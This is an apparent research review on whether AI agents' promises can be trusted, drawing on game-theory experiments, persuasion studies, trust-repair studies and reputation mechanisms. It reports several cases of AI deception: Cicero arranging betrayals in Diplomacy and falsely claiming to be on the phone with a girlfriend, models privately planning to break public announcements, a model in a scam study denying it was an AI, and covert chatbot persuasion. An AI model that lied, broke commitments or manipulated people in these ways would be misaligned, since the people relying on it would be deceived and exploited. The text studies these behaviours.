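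Training might give a model a tendency towards honesty that works like a person's aversion to lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models lie and estimated how much each model values honest actions. Models that valued honesty more lied less often, though the correlation was only moderate. Training can also create competing tendencies. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a tension between models' tendency to be helpful assistants and the demands of competitive play, which makes models especially sensitive to their prompts.

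The deployer's instructions can greatly affect whether an agent does what it says. Wang and colleagues' agents all ran on GPT-4, yet the cooperative ones always kept their agreements while the selfish ones broke most of theirs. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language models playing a sustainability game made false statements about their future moves without being told to deceive, and did so more when the instructions permitted deception. A person talking to a company's chatbot usually cannot read its instructions, and so cannot tell whether they favour honesty.

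Shared payoffs are easier for a listener to assess than an AI agent's program, because the listener needs to know what the program is trying to achieve but not how it works. Shared payoffs can give the listener a reason to believe an announcement in a stag hunt, but not a promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether a good record is enough

Arguably, a machine that has always done what it said it would do can be trusted whether or not it feels guilt. People cannot observe each other's guilt either, and often judge others by their past conduct. A machine's record can even be more useful than a person's, because many copies of the same program may behave alike and a new user can then learn from thousands of earlier conversations.

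Suppose a listener starts with no idea how often an agent keeps its promises and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If the agent keeps all of its first *n* promises, the listener should put the chance that it keeps the next one at

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

which is 92 per cent after 10 promises and 99 per cent after 100.

The calculation assumes that the next promise is like the earlier ones. An agent that gives up 7 points to keep its word may not give up 7,000. The deployer can also change the agent's instructions or replace the model without telling users. A person's dislike of breaking promises gives some reason to expect them to keep a promise in a new situation. A record of kept promises alone gives less reason, and how much less depends on how much the agent's honesty varies between situations, which experimenters can measure.

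### Cicero

An early test of a talking program outside simple games used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then all move at once. Players don't have to do what they said they would. In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 online games against people, and it scored more than twice the human average.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program. The planner chose Cicero's moves for the current turn, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty". In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93 per cent of the messages consistent with the planned moves, compared with 83 per cent when the language model did not receive the plan.

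Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could promise the move it planned at the time and then make a different one. Its planner also covered only the current turn. For later turns, the language model relied on predictions of what a human player would do, so its promises about next year's moves were not based on a plan.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of the games and disputed the claim that Cicero was honest. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have just changed its mind, because it arranged the betrayal before making the promise. In another case, Cicero was offline for ten minutes and then said it was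 on the phone with its girlfriend. Tying messages to planned moves does not prevent this kind of lie.

The transcripts prove that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but they don't show how often it did so. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured this in 24 new games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). The people playing knew that at least one opponent was a program. The researchers used software to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the moves players made.

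| | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.76% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% |
| People to people | 1.5% |

Cicero therefore seems to have broken its word less often than people did, but the measurement is rough. Only about half of the messages that the software flagged contained a broken commitment, and the software missed almost three in ten of all the messages that contained one. It could detect a broken promise about a specific move, but not the betrayal of a general alliance. Because the rates are per message, a player who sends many messages without commitments will also look more honest.

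People nevertheless marked more of Cicero's messages as lies, 14 per cent compared with 7 per cent of the messages they received from other people. They also said they lied to Cicero more often, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it compared with 2 per cent of those to each other.

### Announcements assigned to models

More recent experiments put language models in games with known payoffs and compare their announcements with their moves. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games for three to five players. Each model read the rules, an announcement presented as its own and the other players' announcements, and then chose a move.

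On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases.

| Model | Announcements broken |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% |

Many of these departures did no harm. In one of the games, Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. If a model has announced 5 and another player has announced 1, the model would lose 7 points by keeping to 5, but would earn 1 point by dropping to 1, without lowering anyone else's score. Models broke their announcements 73 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without making the group worse off, and 38 per cent of the time when they could gain only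 at the group's expense.

The models also did not choose their own announcements. Shi and colleagues assigned them every possible combination, including ones that no sensible player would make. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. This is doubtful, since people, at least, seem to feel less bound by words that somebody else chose.

Shi and colleagues also told the model in every prompt to maximise its payout. Experimenters who study promises between people do not normally give this instruction. The study had no comparison group without it, so the high rates may partly reflect obedience to the instruction.

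A second model, GPT-5.1, rated most of the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements as showing little or no awareness of breaking a promise. But the prompt called for only brief reasoning, so a model could have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it.

### Announcements that models wrote themselves

In a later experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models make their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six kinds of game for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

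When all five players ran on the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game.

| Model | A game with few broken | A game with many broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0.0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

The Diner's Dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment but only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it, whatever the others order. But if all five order it, each ends up with 2, compared with 3 if all order the cheap dish.

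GPT-5.2 broke nearly all of its announcements in this game, although it had usually kept its conditional offers in Lancaster. The games, partners and prompts all differed, so it is unclear which mattered most. But anyone who predicted GPT-5.2's conduct at the restaurant from its Lancaster record would have been badly wrong. The low rates in Weakest Link suggest that shared payoffs help, since nobody gains by working less than the rest of the group.

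An agent can break its announcement without exploiting the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 each. GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00. A listener who knew that either group usually did the opposite of what it announced could have predicted its orders well. With two possible moves, an announcement is least informative when it is false half the time.

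Honest announcements do not guarantee cooperation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played together, about 90 per cent of them announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but they still earned 2 each.

In the games with the highest rates of broken announcements, models had planned more than 90 per cent of them, writing privately that they would announce one move and make another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody must bear a cost or everyone suffers a larger one. Only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements there were in its plans. The prompt for the plan may have encouraged deception, however, because it had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say. As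 in the one-shot study, models were also instructed to maximise their outcome.

### False messages when lying pays

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether 18 models would lie for gain by changing the gain and keeping the rest of the game the same. They did not instruct the models to deceive. Each model chose A or B, wrote a free message to another player and then waited for that player's choice. Because the model had already chosen, any message that named the other option was false when written.

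In the competitive version, the model earned points if the two choices matched, and the other player earned points if they differed. A model that had chosen A could therefore gain by saying "B", since a player who believed it would choose A. In another version, neither player could earn points. Eleven of the 18 models sent significantly more false messages in the competitive version than in the version without points. Eleven also sent more when the other player had not yet chosen than when the message came too late to affect the choice.

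The pattern was weaker in a stag hunt, where only four models misstated their choice significantly less often than in the competitive game. In 244 of the false messages there, a model announced the cooperative option but had chosen the safe one, compared with 66 cases of the reverse. Aumann expected this behaviour from players who plan to choose the safe option.

Taylor and Bergen call a false message deceptive if a listener who trusted and acted on it would help achieve the goal in the prompt. This definition does not depend on intentions. They compare it with how biologists say that a bird feigning injury deceives a predator, whether or not the bird understands what it is doing.

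Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false messages in eight of the 18 models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped sending them, but Llama 3 70B still sent many. So an instruction can help, but its effect has to be tested for each model. Several of the models are old, and newer versions may respond differently.

Models that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to adjust their false messages more to the incentives, and versions trained to reason misstated their choices more than ordinary versions. By contrast, *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made openly available models more honest in moral dilemmas. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model reasoning about a dilemma can notice reasons to be honest, while one reasoning about a competitive game can notice that a lie would win points.

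### Advisers that exaggerate

Models do not always take full advantage of an incentive to mislead. *Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser, who in theory is credible only when vague. The bias ranged from 0 to 0.12.

The models instead gave precise reports, typically the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, a model given 0.40 would report 0.52. This is literally false, but a decision maker who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number. Even one who believed the report completely would lose about 0.014 on average, compared with 0.035 from the vague messages that a selfish adviser would send in the most informative equilibrium.

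The models behaved almost the same whether they were told to maximise their own payoff or told that honesty was important. Wang and colleagues' personas, by contrast, had a large effect. A possible reason is that the models in the adviser experiment already had information about their payoffs in every condition, whereas the personas also specified how much GPT-4 should care about its partner.

When the prompt gave the number of intervals in the theoretical solution, Gemini 3.5 Flash could be vague, naming a correct interval in at least 84 per cent of messages, but no model did this without the hint. Vagueness would not have helped against a listener who had learned to correct the exaggeration, so the experiment cannot show what these models would do if it did help.

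Checking statements against facts also misses what a speaker leaves out. In the persuasion game in *Verification Required* (2026), a disclosure condition largely stopped models from inventing information, but they responded by revealing only favourable information. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that agents in marketplaces tend to behave worse when honesty conflicts with payoff.

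### How much trustworthiness models expect

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied how trustworthy models expect a player to be when they have no information about that player. In their trust game, A chooses how much of $10 to send B, the experimenter triples that amount, and B decides how much to return. A gains from sending money only if B returns more than a third of the tripled amount. In earlier experiments with people, B returned 37.2 per cent on average, so an A who sent all $10 would get back about $11.

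Yan and colleagues gave a model the results of five earlier pairs and had it predict what fraction the next B would return. They used the prediction to generate five new results, gave these to the model and repeated the process 30 times. Because each step passed on only five results, the predictions gradually came to reflect the model's prior expectations instead of the starting data.

Among 20 models, GPT-4.1's predictions of how much B would return were closest to human behaviour, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that B would return less than people do. Some models' predictions, such as those of Qwen2.5-72B, had two peaks, which may reflect two kinds of player.

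These are expectations about B, and a model could expect little from others while being trustworthy itself. To test whether a model's expectations are connected to its own behavior, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play B after seeing one earlier result. Predictions based on its elicited expectations correlated at 0.82 with the amounts it returned. Predictions that started by treating every return rate as equally likely did almost as well, at 0.79, so the expectations added little. GPT-5.2 also cooperated reliably with people in Lancaster despite its low expectations.

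### Talk between language models

Messages can help language models coordinate with each other. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2026) found that letting each model send a single word in a four-model stag hunt raised cooperation from 0 to 48.3 per cent. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) tested pairs of small models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with or without one-sentence messages. In most settings, messages made the average level of cooperation change more smoothly from round to round. That makes the models easier to predict but not necessarily more cooperative, since they could also defect steadily.

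Talk worked less well for some agents when Shi and colleagues mixed different models in the Diner's Dilemma. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These payoffs are consistent with the others always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half of rounds with Claude. Letting Llama announce after hearing everyone else increased its losses.

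Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as cheap talk. However, when Llama agents played each other, they almost always ordered the cheap dish, even though they all announced the expensive one. Llama may therefore have been more inclined to cooperate, whatever the others announced. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the other agents' orders the same and changing only their announcements.

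## Exploitation through messages, and what follows a broken promise

In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents broke their word without exploiting anyone when they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. A speaker can also exploit a listener without saying anything false, by inviting the listener to cooperate and then not cooperating in return.

Manipulation concerns how a message changes someone's mind. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. In the trust game, if B tricks A into choosing In and then rolls the die, B has manipulated A but not exploited them.

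### Hard cases

A sincere promise can still leave the listener with nothing. If B promises to roll and does so but gets a 1, A earns nothing, even though B has returned A's trust. If B means to roll when making the promise but later takes the $14 instead, B has not lied but has still exploited A. When B is a chatbot, a technical fault can also leave A with nothing. Suppose the chatbot's program selects a roll, but the connection fails and the game records that it did not roll, so its owner gets $14. Nobody decided to cheat A, but an owner who learns of the fault and keeps the money is exploiting A from then on.

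A true statement can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot has played B in 100 games and rolled in 40 of them, including the last five. It tells A only about the last five. If A knows nothing else about the chatbot and initially treats every rate of rolling as equally likely, A should put the chance of another roll at 6/7, or 86 per cent, and choose In. But if the chatbot goes on rolling 40 per cent of the time, In is worth only $4 on average, compared with $5 for Out. Choosing true facts so that A forms a false belief deceives A, so it is manipulation by Simon's definition.

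The hardest case is a friendly message that makes no claim. A chatbot might write that it is glad to be playing with A and hopes the game goes well, promise nothing, and keep the $14. It has exploited A, but it is less clear whether it has manipulated A. Between people, friendliness is some evidence of goodwill. If a designer adds friendly phrases because they make people choose In, and the phrases have no connection to the program's moves, A is relying on evidence the designer knows to be worthless. That seems close enough to deception to count as manipulation. Taylor and Bergen's definition of a deceptive message would exclude this case and the selective record because it covers only false messages.

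### When trust is reasonable and people still get cheated

Suppose that every agent playing B promises to roll, and that a share *h* of them keep their word. The promise doesn't help A tell which agents will roll, so A can base the decision only on *h*. Choosing In earns A 10*h* dollars on average and Out earns $5, so A gains by trusting when *h* is above one half. B earns $10 by rolling and $14 by not rolling, or 14 − 4*h* dollars on average across agents.

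| Share who keep their word (*h*) | A's average from In | B's average when A chooses In | Exploited, of 100 As who choose In |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $4.00 | $12.40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $12.00 | 50 |
| 0.6 | $6.00 | $11.60 | 40 |
| 0.8 | $8.00 | $10.80 | 20 |
| 1.0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | 0 |

At *h* = 0.6, trusting is reasonable because it earns A an extra dollar on average. Yet of every 100 As who trust, 40 are exploited and another 10 meet an agent that rolls a 1. Half therefore end up with nothing, and they can't tell whether the agent cheated them or rolled a 1. When A chooses In, the pair's average total rises from $10 to $17.60, but A gets only $1 of the increase.

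An A who dislikes being cheated needs better odds. If being cheated feels as bad as losing a further *d* dollars, In is worth 10*h* − *d*(1 − *h*), and A should choose it when

*h* > (5 + *d*)/(10 + *d*)

When *d* is $2.50, the threshold is exactly 0.6, so two people who both know that 60 per cent of agents keep their word can reasonably make different choices.

A company that runs thousands of copies of one agent can choose *h*. If users know *h* and trust the agent whenever *h* is above one half, the company earns $10 a game if the agent always rolls and $11.96 if it rolls 51 per cent of the time. At that lower rate, users gain an average of 10 cents each by trusting, but the agent exploits almost half of them. Users who trust whenever they gain on average therefore give the company a reason to make the agent only as honest as it must be to keep their trust.

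The rate can also depend on the stakes. An agent that rolls in three ordinary games gives up $12 in all. If someone then trusts the agent because of this record and plays for ten times the usual amounts, the agent can keep $140 instead of getting $100 by rolling. The extra $40 is more than the $12 it gave up by being honest earlier.

### A language model in place of a scammer

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals build an emotional relationship with someone by text over weeks or months and then press them to put money into a fraudulent investment. The victim judges the messages by how friends or partners usually behave, and so assumes a high *h* when *h* among scammers is zero.

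Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from these operations and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers, and most of those were human trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to write the messages. In one organisation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff handled the early conversations. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. But the interviews revealed no scam run entirely by a language model, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper.

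The researchers then tested whether a language model could win trust as well as a person could. For seven days, each participant exchanged platonic text messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a member of the university's staff or community who had received six hours of training, and the other was a language model. Participants thought that both were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards and let them delete their data.

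Of the 32 people who started the main study, 22 finished. They rated the model higher than the human on a combined measure of trust (*p* = 0.007), and especially on emotional trust. The difference in reliability ratings could be due to chance (*p* = 0.076). The model persuaded 46 per cent of them to install its app, while the human persuaded 18 per cent.

Those percentages amount to about ten people who installed the model's app and four who installed the human's. Because everyone dealt with both partners, the test depends on those who installed only one of the two apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, six people installed only the model's app and nobody installed only the human's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If one of the four had refused the model's app, the figure would be 7 per cent. The two partners also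 recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred one of them.

The human partners may also have been easy to beat. They chatted as part of their ordinary work, lacked the experience of real scammers and, unlike many of them, were not acting under threat. Participants sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the model, and several described it as attentive and a good listener. They may have trusted it largely because it had unlimited time for them, though a criminal using a language model would have the same advantage.

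After participants learned that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained clues that people had explained away or had no reason to look for. A few became suspicious during the week, but the model denied being an AI and nearly all of them accepted the denial. People tend to cooperate less with machines, but this cannot protect them when they take a machine for a person.

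Installing an app is also a much smaller risk than handing over savings. The experiment is good evidence that a model can gain people's trust over a week and some evidence that they will then do as it asks, but it doesn't show how many would lose money.

### Persuasion by argument

Much larger experiments have measured how well language models change opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 19,000 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

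| Human persuaders | Humans' effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, and their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims.

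People's trust in AI is also a poor indicator of whether it is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and allowed the models to lie. The models could both raise and lower belief in the theory. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it.

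In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which somebody would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly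 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The chatbot could make its covert arguments only when the user happened to raise the subject, so the small effect doesn't mean that such arguments are weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

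### Why winning trust is different

Changing someone's opinion of a policy differs from getting them to trust a player in a game. A listener can compare an argument about policy with other sources, and the persuader makes no later choice that determines whether the listener loses. In the trust game, the message is about what the speaker will do, which the listener cannot look up, and the loss comes from the speaker's choice. Someone who gives 20 pence to Save the Children after a persuasive chat has not been exploited if the charity receives the money, but would have been defrauded if the speaker kept it.

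A change of opinion must last until election day to affect a vote, but trust needs to last only until the listener acts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This decline is reassuring about politics but much less so about money, because the listener may have already paid during the conversation.

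Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside experiments, although any campaign could use the technology. Even if that is true of politics, it may not be true of fraud, because a campaign has to persuade many voters, whereas a scam can be profitable if one person in a thousand complies.

People's attitudes to machines may also have opposite effects in the two settings. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' views on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and were persuaded more, than those who believed they were talking to a person. In pilot studies, people said an AI was harder to persuade, and many thought its position was fixed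 in advance, so participants may have seen little point in arguing.

A player who knows that a machine has a fixed position in a game can rely on the machine or exploit it. People asked the Lancaster chatbot about its strategy more often than people asked each other about theirs. Knowing that a partner is a machine could therefore make someone less critical of its arguments and more willing to take advantage of its cooperation.

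### New promises and apologies between people

After a betrayal, the speaker can apologise, deny it or promise to do better. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied apologies and new promises in a seven-round trust game with 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, which tripled it to $18. The partner then decided how much to return.

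The researchers controlled the partner, although participants believed they were playing with a real person. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants saw the partner's decision every round, even when they had kept their money. Before each of the first two rounds, half of them also received a false message saying that the partner would return $12. Before round 3, some received a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither. The apology admitted fault and expressed regret but offered no explanation or compensation.

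The next table shows how much these messages changed the share of people who passed their money in round 3, compared with sending nothing. The figures are derived from a statistical model that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the choices.

| Message before round 3 | Partner had sent no messages before | Partner had lied twice |
|---|---|---|
| New promise | +58 points | +7 points |
| Apology | +6 points | −1 point |
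| Promise and apology | +53 points | +2 points |

A promise restored trust quickly when the partner had been selfish but silent, and did very little to restore it when the partner had already broken two promises. The apology made no significant difference in either case. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the apology may have been too general or too short, and that compensation or an explanation might have helped.

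Good conduct eventually restored trust about as well as the new promise did. By round 6, after the partner had returned $9 three times, people who had received only the promise were no longer significantly more likely to pass their money than people who had received no message. The effect of earlier lies lasted longer. Among participants who received no message before round 3, those the partner had deceived were still 36 percentage points less likely to pass in round 6. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers from deception, but seven rounds can't show this, because their long-run figures extend the fitted curve beyond the end of the game.

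Recovery would probably have been slower in ordinary life, because people in this experiment learned about the partner's good conduct without taking any risk. Someone who stops lending to an unreliable friend does not usually find out that the friend would have repaid the next three loans.

Lying was still profitable at first. Averaged over all the messages before round 3, a partner who lied would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who was equally selfish but silent. In the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round and the silent partner $6.48. Lying therefore gained $7.14 over the first two rounds and then lost $2.53 a round, so it was profitable overall only if the relationship ended within two more rounds. A chatbot that meets a stranger in every conversation, or a scammer who disappears after the payment, avoids the later losses.

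### A robot that broke its promise

In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati studied what happens after a robot breaks a promise. At Yale University, 82 participants each played ten one-minute rounds of a tablet game against Echo, a small humanoid robot, scoring points by shooting asteroids. In some rounds, one player received a power-up that could either destroy every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent for 15 seconds.

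Before round 3, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant, but during the round it did. It then exclaimed either that it had hit the wrong button or that it was delighted to have immobilised them. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In round 4, the participant received a power-up and could retaliate.

| Echo's reaction during the round | Echo's statement afterwards | Participants who immobilised Echo in round 4 |
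|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | Apology | 14.3% |
| "Wrong button" | Denial | 28.6% |
| Delight | Apology | 30.0% |
| Delight | Denial | 60.0% |

Retaliation was about twice as common after a denial as after an apology, and about twice as common after delight as after a claimed mistake. People who immobilised the robot usually gave up some points to do it, since this power-up earned them 58 points on average and the asteroid one earned 90. Many of them said they wanted to get back at Echo, although most participants also mentioned strategy. When participants received power-ups in rounds 6 and 9, Echo's reaction in round 3 no longer made a significant difference to retaliation.

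Every participant heard either an apology or a denial, so the experiment does not show whether apologising helped or denying made matters worse. The denial after the delighted reaction was also absurd, because the participant had just heard Echo celebrate. Participants might have responded better to a more plausible denial.

Between people, denial sometimes repairs trust better than an apology. Sebo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants watched recorded interviews with an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly, either through ignorance of the tax code or on purpose. Participants trusted the applicant more after an apology when the accusation was incompetence, and more after a denial when it was dishonesty. This is probably because one dishonest act reveals more about a person's character than one mistake reveals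 about their ability, so admitting to dishonesty damages trust more than admitting to a mistake.

Participants' ratings of Echo partly followed this pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it 3.54 for trust when it apologised for a mistake and 2.73 when it denied one. After the delighted reaction, they trusted it slightly more if it denied what it had done, but the difference could be due to chance. Yet this denial provoked the most retaliation in round 4. Participants gave the ratings after the whole game, when their anger may have passed.

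The excuse about the wrong button led to the least retaliation, but it was a lie about the cause of the betrayal. The researchers had programmed Echo to immobilise everybody, and the participants had no way to check the excuse. Sebo and colleagues warn against designing robots that repair trust with such lies. In the interview experiment, a denial that later turned out to be false left the applicant less trusted than an apology did.

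Twenty participants said they had answered Echo's promise with their own promise not to immobilise it. Of these, 90 per cent never immobilised it, compared with 52 per cent of the others. This is surprising, since Echo had broken its own promise, and since people in Wang and colleagues' experiment broke most of their agreements with agents that never broke theirs. However, participants gave up nothing by keeping their promise to Echo, because the asteroid power-up was worth more. People who promise readily may also be more forgiving. Those who had made a promise rated Echo as more trustworthy than the others did, even though it had betrayed both groups.

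### When an apology is cheap talk

A betrayer wants to regain the victim's trust whether they intend to reform or to cheat again. If they lose nothing by apologising, both kinds of betrayer will do it, so the apology doesn't help the victim tell which kind they are facing. The promise to roll fails in the trust game for the same reason.

An apology may do little to restore trust, even if unreliable people apologise less often than reliable ones. Suppose half of all partners keep 90 per cent of their promises and the other half keep 10 per cent. A partner who breaks one promise has a 10 per cent chance of being reliable. If reliable partners always apologise and only half of the unreliable ones do, an apology raises that chance to 18 per cent. Without any apology, one kept promise after the broken one would raise it to 50 per cent, and a second would raise it to 90 per cent.

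This agrees with Schweitzer and colleagues' finding that good conduct restored trust and an apology did not. It may also explain why a new promise worked much better for a partner that had been silent. Participants had seen that partner act selfishly but never break a promise.

Compensation can make an apology informative about whether a partner will cheat again. In Schweitzer and colleagues' game, a partner who is trusted again earns $18 by cheating or $9 a round by sharing. Suppose a partner who cheats again is never trusted after that, while one who shares can expect five more rounds. If the victim demands $20 before trusting again, a partner who plans to cheat would lose $2 by paying, while one who plans to share would gain $25. For any demand between $18 and $45, only a partner who plans to share would gain by paying. If only one round is left, no amount distinguishes the two, because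 sharing then earns less than cheating.

An apology can also reveal something without costing money. In the trust game with the die, if A ends up with nothing, A cannot tell whether B rolled. If B then says "I'm sorry, I kept the money," A can believe it, because a B who only wanted to look good would have blamed the die. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, participants had already seen their partner return nothing, so they learned nothing new from the apology.

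Even a believable confession doesn't make the speaker's next promise reliable. "It won't happen again" is a new promise, and it needs the same support as the one the speaker broke. A person who is ashamed of having cheated may act differently next time because they remember the shame. A chatbot that keeps no memory of a conversation will run the same program with the same instructions for its next user, whatever it said to the last one, unless somebody has changed them.

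## What can make a machine's message reliable

Player A learns nothing from a promise to roll if an agent that plans to keep the $14 can make it just as easily. The promise becomes informative if the agent's owner would lose something when the agent breaks it, or if A can see a feature of the agent that its owner cannot fake.

### Reputation

In the original trust game, nobody learns whether B rolled, so B has no record to protect. If a platform published every choice an agent made, users could choose In only with agents that had never broken a promise. An agent that broke its promise and kept $14 instead of $10 would gain $4 in that game, but users would then choose Out, leaving it with $5 instead of $10 in every later game. With an 80 per cent chance of another game each time, it could expect four more games and so a loss of $20. Keeping the promise earns at least as much as breaking it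 whenever the chance of another game is at least 4/9.

There is some evidence that published records work for human sellers. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes in a market for expert services, but letting customers diagnose their own problems did not.

A record does not deter cheating if the agent can return under a new name. If users trust newcomers, an agent that cheats and changes its name after every game earns $14 each time, while an honest one earns $10. A registration fee of more than $4 per name would remove the profit from cheating, and honest agents would pay it only once. For games played at ten times the stakes, the fee would have to exceed $40. Alternatively, users could choose Out in every agent's first game. An agent that changed its name each time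 it cheated would then alternate between earning $5 and $14. Its average of $9.50 per game would be less than the $10 an honest agent earns in each game after its first. However, each honest newcomer and its first user would both give up $5.

Changing the model behind a name is harder to stop, because the name keeps its record. Suppose an agent has kept 100 promises, and its owner then secretly replaces the model with one that never rolls. If users start with no idea how honest the agent is and give every past game equal weight, they will keep choosing In until broken promises are as common as kept ones, so the new model can cheat 100 of them.

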